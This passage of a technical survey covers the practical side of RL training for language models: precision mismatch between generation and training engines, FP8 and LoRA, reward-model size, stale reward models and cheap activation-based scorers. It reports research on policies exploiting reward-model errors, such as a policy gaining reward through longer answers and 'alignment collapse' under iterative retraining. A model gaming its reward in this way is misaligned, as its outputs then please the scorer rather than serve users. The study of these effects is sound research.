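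min(π_train/π_gen, C),

where both probabilities come from the weights that wrote the response. With C = 2, a token that the trainer rates at 0.5 and the generating engine at 0.1 counts double instead of five times. The cap works like the one that CISPO puts on the importance ratios of stale responses. The trainer also needs an extra forward pass to compute π_train, which Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, put at about 25% of the training cost.

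PPO's clipping may drop tokens before the policy has changed at all if the generating engine's probability is put directly into the ratio, although this approach seems simpler. In the VeXact experiments, the training reward fell to about 0.4 with this approach, compared with 0.93 for matched engines.

The correction has had mixed results. It improved training for Yao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model but made little difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose engines already agreed fairly closely. Qi and colleagues found that it only delayed collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve 20–80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy on them.

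| Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16 | 73–84% | Collapsed |
| With capped token weights | 82–88% | Collapsed |
| With whole-response weights, dropping extreme responses | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 in both engines | 99% | Stable |

The ranges cover two software frameworks. In the VeXact experiments, capping token weights and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch together came close to the exact engine's results. A developer who has to stay in BF16 should probably use both.

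### More precision in the right place

Qi and colleagues reduce the mismatch by using FP16 for both generation and training. FP16 takes as much memory as BF16 and runs as fast, but it rounds eight times more finely. The mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller than with BF16. FP16's narrow range can turn small gradients into zeros, so the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. Common training software already does this, but Qi and colleagues warn that very large models might still exceed FP16's range.

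The gain in mathematics comes from training on probabilities that match those used in generation, not from more precise generation by itself. Before any training, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about equally well in BF16, FP16 and FP32. FP32 generation also stabilised BF16 training, but it was nearly three times slower.

Another option is to use FP32 only for the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Khatri and colleagues did this in both engines, and it raised the fitted ceiling of their 8-billion-parameter model from 0.52 to 0.61 on mathematics with a checker, a bigger rise than they got from enlarging the batch. The change takes little extra compute. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the output layer has about 0.5 billion parameters, so the chip reads 17 gigabytes per pass instead of 16.

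The gain depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the FP32 layer from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well, perhaps because the CISPO loss is less sensitive to bad ratios. The larger Scout model, a mixture of experts, still benefited from the layer. In such models, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts in the two engines, which changes its probability much more than ordinary rounding does. Some systems therefore record which experts the generating engine used for each token and use the same ones in training.

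### Making the engines identical

Developers can also remove the mismatch by making both engines add numbers in the same order. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run on grade-school mathematics in which the two engines' results matched to the last bit. The reward rose faster and higher than without matching, but training was 2.4 times slower.

*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reduced the extra time to 25%. On eight H100s, with a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the average step took 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225. The reward was no better after 50 steps. That may be too few steps to show a benefit, since the VeXact comparison took 280 to go wrong, but 25% is a lot of extra time for a precaution when FP16 adds none. Matching the engines may be more useful in a short run to test whether mismatch makes a recipe unstable.

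### Training on 8-bit responses

Generating responses in 8 bits while training in BF16 deliberately widens the mismatch between generation and training. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that generating in either INT8 or FP8 clearly reduced accuracy in mathematics. When they corrected for the mismatch with capped weights, accuracy matched that of BF16 generation with the same correction and beat BF16 generation without it. Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern for FP8 on Qwen3-8B.

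Xi and colleagues are more pessimistic. The table shows average scores on several mathematics and science benchmarks after training on mathematics. They don't mention any correction for the runs in the middle column.

| Model and length limit | BF16 throughout | FP8 generation, BF16 training | FP8 in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 tokens | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8,000 tokens | 56.9 | Did not converge | 55.9 |
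| Qwen3-8B-Base, 8,000 tokens | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16,000 tokens | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 16,000 tokens | 64.0 | Did not converge | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, harder problems | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

FP8 generation did little harm with a strong model on easy problems, or with responses under about 4,000 tokens. A short trial on easy prompts could therefore miss the harm.

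Xi and colleagues address this by using FP8 for the trainer's matrix multiplications too, with the same rounding rules in both engines. The trainer still keeps a more precise copy of the weights. Their method made whole steps 1.16 times faster for an 8-billion-parameter model, saving 14% of the time, but five of the six scores were 0.9–3.0 points below BF16. A BF16 run that stopped 14% earlier might well lose less than that, so the method would have to save more time to be clearly worthwhile. Qiu and colleagues also tried FP8 in both engines, with capped weights, and their accuracy stayed close to BF16.

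The two programs may scale and round numbers differently even when both are set to "FP8". When Anyscale used this setup with a 4-billion-parameter model, training became unstable within 70 steps, and the average importance ratio stayed near 0.75 instead of 1.

*QuRL* (2026) points out that a single update may be too small to change an 8-bit weight. In the block described earlier, the FP8 numbers near 0.05 are 0.0032 apart. If each update moves a weight by about 10⁻⁶, the weight can take thousands of updates to reach the next number. Weights near a rounding boundary change much sooner, so the generating policy still changes, but unevenly. *QuRL* rescales the weights to reduce the rounding noise and make the updates larger, and its rollouts were 20–80% faster than at full precision.

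In *AIS*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that the mismatch from low-precision generation adds noise that helps the policy explore early in training, but can later bias the updates enough to make training collapse.

Generating in 8 bits should be safer in preference training, where responses are shorter, but this is an inference because these studies used mathematics and similar tasks with checkable answers. A reward model's scores might also not reflect small changes in tone or in which requests the policy refuses.

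### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

Wx + s·B(Ax),

where A and B are thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the *rank* is 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W, or 0.8%. The product BA is as large as W, but it can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. B usually starts at zero, so the policy starts out identical to the original model.

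Rank-16 adapters on every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model have about 40 million parameters. At the 16 bytes per trained parameter used earlier, full training takes 112 gigabytes before activations, while a frozen model with adapters takes 14.6. After each update, the trainer needs to send the generating engine only 80 megabytes of new weights instead of 14 gigabytes.

The savings in time are much smaller. The trainer no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights, but it must still pass gradients through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers. An update therefore takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N. On the example chip, this shortens a step without a critic by 8%, from 16.4 to 15.1 seconds. Generation is no faster, because the chip still reads every original weight. Unsloth's *FP8 Reinforcement Learning* describes a system in which generation takes 96% of the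 run, so making generation 1.15 times faster sped up the whole run by the same factor.

Adapters combine well with low precision because the base weights are frozen. A developer can round those weights once and keep the adapter in higher precision, so that small updates aren't lost. Unsloth saved about 30 gigabytes by storing the base of a 32-billion-parameter model in FP8. Xi and colleagues mention a system called QeRL that uses a 4-bit base and trains a model of the same size on a single GPU. The engine should keep such an adapter separate, because merging it into the rounded weights could erase its updates.

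Adapters don't fix engine mismatch, though. Qi and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on mathematics with capped token weights. The BF16 run collapsed after about 600 steps, while the FP16 run stayed stable.

### One base for several models

One frozen base model can serve as all four PPO models. The policy is the base with the policy's adapter switched on, and the reference model is the base with every adapter off. The reward model and the critic each add their own adapter and a small output layer that produces a score.

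| Memory for 7-billion-parameter models, before activations and caches | Separate models | Shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen base | – | 14 GB |
| Policy | 112 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Critic | 112 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Reference | 14 GB | 0 |
| Reward model | 14 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Total | 252 GB | about 15 GB |

Sharing the base saves no arithmetic, since each model still needs its own pass over every response. It also requires the reward model to be the same size as the policy, which rules out the larger reward models that delayed overoptimisation in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A developer could share the base among the other three models and use some of the saved memory for a larger, separate reward model.

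### When adapters match full training

The early evidence on LoRA comes from training with learned rewards. In *PERL* (2024), Sidahmed and colleagues at Google used LoRA for both the reward model and the policy, and compared it with full training on seven benchmarks. LoRA performed about as well, trained faster and used less memory.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, examined when this holds. In reinforcement learning on mathematics with checked answers, adapters matched full training even at rank 1. They needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full training, and they worked best when applied to all of the model's layers rather than only the attention layers. In supervised training, adapters fell behind once the dataset held more information than they could store, and large batches hurt them more than they hurt full training. If large batches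 also hurt adapters in reinforcement learning, this could matter for long runs, where Khatri and colleagues found that large batches raise the maximum performance a model can reach.

Schulman attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning provides per response. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. A reward model's score carries more than one bit, but even at 10 bits per response, the total would be 3.2 million bits, far below the capacity of a rank-16 adapter.

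By the same argument, an adapter has plenty of capacity to learn a reward model's mistakes, so a low rank is unlikely to prevent overoptimisation. There is little direct evidence on this, or on whether adapters and low precision change refusals, honesty or length-controlled win rates.

Low precision complicates evaluation. Training improves the policy as the training engine computes it, but users get the version that the generating engine computes, perhaps in 8 bits. Qi and colleagues call this difference the *deployment gap*. A developer should therefore run preference and safety tests in the engine and number format that users will get.

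## How small a reward model can be and how long it can stay frozen

A reward model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process a token, so a larger model needs more compute for scoring. A 72-billion-parameter reward model takes 144 billion operations per token, while generating a token with an 8-billion-parameter policy and then training on it takes 64 billion. If the reward model processed every token, scoring would take more than twice as much compute as generation and training together.

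The table shows the effect on a step without a critic on the example chip. (It ignores the fact that a 72-billion-parameter model takes 144 gigabytes and wouldn't fit.)

| Reward model | Operations per token | Scoring time | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 billion | 0.1 s | 15.2 s |
| 8 billion | 16 billion | 1.3 s | 16.4 s |
| 72 billion | 144 billion | 11.5 s | 26.6 s |

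Shrinking the reward model from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion shortens the step by only 7%, while enlarging it to 72 billion lengthens the step by 62%. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from avoiding very large reward models, provided the policy turns out as well without them.

A large reward model adds less compute to the training of a reasoning model if it scores only the final answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters this way, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Suppose a response has 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. Generating the response and training an 8-billion-parameter policy on it take 288 trillion operations. Scoring the whole response would add 648 trillion, but scoring only the answer adds 72 trillion.

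The reasoning still affects training because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the policy never finishes reasoning, the system sends the reward model the whole unfinished text. This text usually gets a low score because the reward model wasn't trained on such text, and the low score discourages rambling. Ordinary chat responses have no reasoning to leave out, so this method doesn't save compute on them.

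### Four reward models and one policy

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes as reward models, using 82,000 preference pairs. They tested each on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 response pairs in which the reward model must score the better response higher.

| Reward model | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 91.98% | 93.22% | 93.56% | 95.15% |

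The gap between the smallest and the largest looks modest, but it means that the error rate falls from 8.0% to 4.9%.

They then used these reward models to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, with the same recipe. The 72B reward model led to the highest style-controlled score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge. With the 7B reward model, the score depended heavily on whether the evaluators controlled for style. This policy had learned to gain reward by writing longer answers, while response lengths were much more stable with the 72B model. The researchers had already noticed that their smaller reward models gave more weight to a response's style than to its overall quality.

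The 72B reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, although the training prompts contained no mathematics. A checker grades those answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the difference. On programming benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%.

Training with the 7B reward model was also unstable, and Wang and colleagues added techniques to delay the collapse of training. The table shows the best checkpoint before each run collapsed.

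| Techniques, with the 7B reward model | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Also giving each response equal weight | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Also limiting extreme rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The second technique averages the loss within each response first, so long responses no longer count more than short ones. The third standardises the rewards within a group and squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1.

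Together, the techniques extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps, but it is doubtful that the last 400 steps helped. Over those steps, the ordinary score rose by 2.1 points, while the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 points and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2 points. The policy may have been learning a more appealing style during part of the extra training.

With the 72B reward model, the techniques were unnecessary. The policy scored 89.4 under style control without them and 89.1 with them. However, this test used the team's own 8B model, which already scored 70 on ArenaHard before training. Because the two sets of runs differ in both the policy and the reward model, they don't show that the larger reward model alone made training stable. If it did, it would offset a little of the compute it adds, because a run without a KL penalty needs no reference model.

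### Where extra size stops helping

A reward model can usefully be larger than the policy it trains. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used online DPO to train policies to write stories. The judges were Qwen3 models that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after reasoning. A judge that answers immediately generates only one token, so it uses little more compute than a reward model that reads the same text. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes was the gold evaluator and labelled the smaller judges' training data.

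The researchers turned the gold evaluator's preferences into Elo ratings, as in chess. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and immediate verdicts, the average of each run's five best ratings was:

| Judge | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Elo | 1467 | 1513 | 1630 |

The 163-point gap between the 4B and 14B judges means that the gold evaluator would prefer a story from the policy trained with the 14B judge about 72% of the time. Doubling the policy to 8 billion parameters and keeping the 4B judge gave a score of 1645, nearly the same as enlarging the judge to 14B. The larger judge is probably the better choice for a model with many users, because it runs only during training, while a larger policy uses more compute for every answer.

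These ratings come from an evaluator in the same model family as the judges and policies, so human readers might see smaller gains. In the run where both the policy and the judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line. Any reader would notice this, but the ratings don't reflect it, and a judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect it.

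In other tasks, the benefit of a larger scoring model levels off. *RANGER* (2026) describes an agent that searches a graph of documents, with a language model scoring the relevance of what it retrieves. With an 8-billion-parameter scorer, the agent did worse than a baseline method. A 24-billion-parameter scorer improved the agent's results substantially, but a 128-billion-parameter scorer added very little more.

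The smallest reward model in that experiment gave the highest rewards, and the largest gave the lowest. Anyone who chose between them by comparing training curves would have picked the smallest, which was the worst.

*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) reports a more gradual improvement for a 7-billion-parameter policy that answers questions about images. Ordinary Qwen2.5-Instruct models supplied the reward. On the visual benchmark V*, accuracy rose from 69.1% before training to 80.1% with a 7B reward model, 85.9% with 14B, 88.0% with 32B and 90.1% with 72B. The 14B model provided 80% of the largest model's gain with about a fifth of the scoring compute.

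### What small reward models can do

Better training data can partly make up for a reward model's small size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The team assembled 40 million preference pairs, using human annotators to guide LLM judges, and curated 26 million of them. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher on average across seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model. Preparing this much data takes compute, but anyone who downloads the finished model doesn't have to repeat that work.

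The choice of starting model also affects how well a reward model performs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench results by 3–14% without increasing the compute needed for scoring.

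Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, used much smaller models, with 150 and 400 million parameters. These models use the text on both sides of each token, whereas an ordinary language model uses only the text before it. The input contains a prompt, two responses and a sentence with a blank for the number of the better response, which the model fills in. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety.

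| RewardBench accuracy | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| One model for everything, 400M | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The 400M specialists roughly matched a model 175 times their size on reasoning but did much worse on chat, where automatic checks are least likely to be available. The comparison also favours the small models, because they take both responses as input at once, while an ordinary reward model scores each separately.

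That format uses up part of the saving in training. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so comparing all of them means processing 56 responses. At 0.8 billion operations per token, this takes 40% as much arithmetic as scoring the eight responses once with a 7-billion-parameter model. Comparing each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the first position, raises this to 80%. Such a model would make more sense in online DPO, which needs only one comparison per prompt.

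High average accuracy can hide particular weaknesses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of a good answer and a flawed one that imitates it, for example by citing an unsupported authority. The flawed legal answers had almost the same length and structure as the good ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model preferred the good answer 67.5% of the time, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same series did so 82.8% of the time. Larger models did not always do better. A 20-billion-parameter model from another family scored 79.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter one chose the good answer only 21% of the time when the flawed version omitted necessary caveats.

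Liu, Bo and their co-authors also found a repair that requires no training. A reward model's score is w · h, where h is its internal state at the end of the response and w is a list of fixed weights. They average the difference in h between flawed and good answers over the pairs that fool the model, which gives a direction v for each type of flaw. With a single direction of length 1, they replace w with

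w − α(w · v)v,

so the score no longer rises, or rises less, when h moves towards that flaw. With several flaws they remove all the directions together. On the types of flaw they targeted, this raised the rate of choosing the good answer by 21 points on average, and scoring costs no more than before. These are tests on fixed pairs, and a policy in training could still find flaws that nobody had targeted.

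### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

*CodeScaler* (2026) describes reward models that score programs without running them. A policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 35.4% on programming benchmarks, while one trained with an 8-billion-parameter general reward model averaged 29.3%. Yet the general model had the higher accuracy on RM-Bench, a test similar to RewardBench, at 81.5% against 78.8%. It was also better at picking the best of eight finished programs. (Within the CodeScaler series, larger models did better at everything.)

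*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) studied the difference between selecting responses and training on them. In the benchmark, a reward model picks the one correct response out of four, mostly for prompts that developers have never seen. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses.

For PPO the relationship was much weaker. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Low-scoring reward models produced poor policies, but above a benchmark score of about 50, a better reward model made little difference. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged about 60. Many of the nine tasks have checkable answers, so these averages may miss differences in tone or honesty.

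Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all, mainly because they were built from a different starting model. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a bad match for the Tulu policy, although both descend from the same pretrained Llama model. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise applying the recipe of a good reward model to one's own model instead of downloading an existing reward model, even though downloading takes the least compute.

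Wang and colleagues had the same problem with prompts. Training was often unstable on prompts from outside the reward model's training data, so they reused prompts from that data. But their 72B reward model successfully trained policies from a newer Qwen generation, so starting the reward model and the policy from different models isn't always harmful.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers one explanation for the weak link between accuracy and results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy's updates also depend on the distances between them. Take four responses, from worst to best:

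| | Worst | Second | Third | Best | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 6 of 6 | 0.0001 |
| Reward model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 of 6 | 1.25 |

Reward model A is perfectly accurate, but its largest advantage is 0.015, compared with 1.5 for B. Without rescaling, B moves the policy about a hundred times as fast, and mostly in the right direction. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would enlarge A's differences along with any noise in them.

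The researchers first put all their reward models on the same scale, so low variance doesn't just reflect a model's units. A model can still have low variance if it mainly separates responses that the policy rarely writes, such as nonsense, from all the others.

The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models, and a sixth was made by compressing the gold scores without changing their order.

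| Share of pairs from the policy itself | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Compressed gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other models' responses | 76.2% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 63.0% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 58.7% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 66.0% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

A standard benchmark measures something like the first row, so it would rank the 0% model well above the 100% one. Only the second row matters in training, and it reverses that order. Despite its perfect accuracy, the compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward.

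After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. With a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall, and the more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL.

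Choosing a late reward model checkpoint for its accuracy can also lead to a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues found that a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. A developer with several candidates would do better to train a policy briefly with each and compare gold win rates, and to measure accuracy on response pairs that the policy wrote.

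### How a frozen reward model ages

A frozen reward model needs no new labels, its old scores stay valid, and a rise in reward always means the same thing. But the policy changes during training and may start writing responses unlike any that the reward model learned from. Larger reward models delayed overoptimisation in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, but increasing the size doesn't remove the problem.

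Retraining the reward model in full after every policy update would be far too slow. On the example chip, training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 pairs of 500-token responses takes about 2.7 hours, while 800 steps of policy training take 3.6 hours. Occasional retraining on 5,000 new pairs is practical because it takes only 10 minutes, and the labels are likely to cost more than the compute.

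A developer can check whether a frozen reward model is still accurate by having people or a strong judge model label 500 pairs of responses from the current version of the language model, then comparing those labels with the reward model's preferences. This measures accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to detect a serious decline.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes periodically retraining the reward model without new labels. The method gives the old preference pairs importance weights, so that pairs resembling the current policy's responses count more. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write the first response in a pair and twice as likely to write the second, the exact weight is 3 × 2 = 6. Retraining makes the reward model more accurate on responses the current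 policy tends to write, but less accurate on those it has moved away from. The paper also shows that ordinary RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data from the starting model.

Like importance weighting for stale responses, reweighting the old pairs can put nearly all the weight on a few of them when the texts are long. If the policy has found a trick that appears in none of the old pairs, reweighting also cannot train the reward model to give that trick a low score.

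*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also avoids new labels. It starts with a reward model trained on older preferences and, during PPO, keeps adapting it to the policy's latest, unlabelled responses. Compared with using a frozen reward model, training was faster and the policy did better on a separate test set.

### Retraining only the last part

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every step but leave its language model frozen. Their method, R2M, also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal state:

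1. While the policy writes a response, the system saves the state of its last layer at each token.
2. The reward model reads the response as usual and summarises it in one internal state.
3. A small attention module uses that summary to pick out relevant information from the policy's saved states. The scoring layer then scores a mixture of the original summary and this new information, which gets more weight as training goes on.
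4. After each policy update, the system takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preference pair. It trains only the attention module and the scoring layer on these pairs, with an extra term that spreads the scores within a group further apart.

For two 8-billion-parameter models, the attention module has about 34 million parameters, or 0.4% of the reward model. The saved states take about 4 megabytes for a 512-token response, so sending them could slow down a system that keeps the two models on different machines.

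The table shows results with RLOO. The chat policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the summarisation policy was Pythia-2.8B.

| Win rate | Chat, length-controlled | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Retraining only the scoring layer | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Retraining only the scoring layer improved results in chat but hurt them in summarisation, where it was 8 points worse than leaving the reward model frozen. The policy's internal states seem to carry useful information, because replacing them with random noise lowered R2M's chat result to 25.4%. After training, R2M's accuracy on held-out human-style preference pairs was 78.6%, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model.

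The method's weak point is that its labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model gives its highest score to a response that exploits it, the next update treats that response as the better one. Huang and colleagues report that R2M moved the policy further from its starting point than a frozen reward model did. The higher win rates suggest that this extra movement did no harm within their runs, which used about 51,000 chat responses. A longer run would need regular gold scores to show when the movement starts to do harm.

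### When retraining reinforces the errors

When the reward model is retrained on newly labelled responses, the policy generates the responses it learns from, which is a flaw in an approach that otherwise seems safer. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe this problem in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* and treat it as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds.

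A policy that took the response into account would maximise

current score + effect of this response on the reward model's later scores.

If the reward model overrates a response, retraining on that response should lower its score, so a policy optimized with future retraining in mind is less likely to produce it. Ordinary training ignores this effect. It optimizes the policy for the current score, which favors high-scoring responses, including ones the reward model overrates, and the new training data comes from these responses. The researchers argue that retraining on such narrow data can reinforce the errors the policy is exploiting, and they call the result *alignment collapse*.

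In a small simulation with a known true reward, ordinary retraining first brought the policy closer to the best behaviour, but the policy then drifted away. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and ordinary retraining worked much better with a larger one. A developer who uses a small reward model to save compute may therefore find it harder to keep that model up to date.

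Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimization*, adds an estimate of the missing term to the score. For a single response, a simplified version is

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the current score, U is the true quality and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly retraining on the response would change its score. An overrated response loses points and an underrated one gains them. Since U is usually unknown, a second version looks at how the score changed in the last retraining. If it fell from 8.0 to 7.4, the reward model was probably overrating the response and may still be, so the correction lowers the score further.

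The researchers tried both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. They retrained only the last layer of a small reward model, and a frozen language model, rather than people, supplied the preferences. Another language model then compared the answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Compared with ordinary retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Ties as half |
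|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the preference model | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Correction using past scores | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |

The first version needs extra preference judgements while it selects responses, which a reward model is supposed to make unnecessary. The second is practical, but its advantage is small. Neither comparison includes a frozen reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining the reward model is worse than freezing it.

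A simpler precaution is to keep some of the old pairs when retraining. In the Pythia experiment, a reward model trained only on the policy's own responses was 13 points less accurate on other models' responses than one trained on none of the policy's responses. When a quarter of the training pairs were old ones, the reward model recovered 10 of those points and lost less than half a point of accuracy on the policy's own responses. The old pairs already have labels, so they add only training time.

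## Cheaper scoring with internal activations, judges and routing

Even a carefully retrained reward model can miss errors that a judge finds by reasoning in writing. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer can look past an attractive style, a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the better response 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with no special training as a judge, picked it 78.9% of the time (Xu, Lu and colleagues, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, 2025). But such a judge takes far longer to produce a score.

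### The work behind one score

A *readout*, or *probe*, is a small formula that computes a score from a language model's *activations*, the internal numbers the model produces anyway while generating or reading text. The alternatives are one pass of a reward model, a judge's written reasoning, and a *pairwise model*, which reads two responses to the same prompt together and outputs how much better the first is.

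To cancel any bias towards the first position, a pairwise model can compare every ordered pair in a group of K responses. This takes K(K − 1) calls, because each response can come first with any of the other K − 1 second. That makes 12 calls for K = 4 and 56 for K = 8. Each call covers two responses, so for K = 4 the pairwise model reads six times as many response tokens as a reward model does. (An engine that keeps the KV cache for the prompt and first response can cut this to four times.)

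The table gives estimates for scoring 64 responses on the example chip, with four responses per prompt and 500 tokens per response. Every scorer uses an 8-billion-parameter model, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens per verdict.

| Scorer | Tokens read | Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout of activations already computed | 0 | 0 | A few milliseconds |
| Reward model | 32,000 | 0 | 1.3 s |
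| Judge, one verdict per response | 32,000 | 64,000 | 6.3 s |
| Pairwise model, every ordered pair | 192,000 | 0 | 7.7 s |
| Judge, every ordered pair | 192,000 | 192,000 | 15.4 s |

The rest of a step without a critic takes 15.1 seconds, so a reward model lengthens the step by 9% and a judge that compares every ordered pair doubles it. These increases are smaller if the system does some of the scoring during generation.

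Judges that developers trust are usually much larger than this, and size alone can make even a single pass slow. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a 26-billion-parameter scorer that outputs the probability that an answer is correct without generating text. Scoring 256 responses, with the answer options in both orders, took 146 seconds of a 340-second training step.

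### SWIFT

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a readout called SWIFT. It scores a response from the activations of the model that wrote it:

1. For each token, join the activations from all layers into one long list. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means 33 layers (counting the input layer) of 4,096 numbers each, or about 135,000 numbers.
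2. Compute two weighted sums of the list. One is the token's score r. A sigmoid function turns the other into a weight g between 0 and 1.
3. Score the response with the weighted average R = Σ(g × r) / Σg.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The response's weighted average score is 1.95/1.5 = 1.3, while a plain average would give 0.5. The weights let a few informative tokens, such as those in the final answer, count for more than filler.

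Two weighted sums over 135,000 numbers need about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models used for comparison have about 7 to 13 billion. Guo and his co-authors trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight solutions to each question, each labeled right or wrong. They then used it to pick the best solution from pools of 4, 16 or 64 finished ones. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over the three pool sizes and three language models.

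| Scorer | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT | Code comprehension | HellaSwag |
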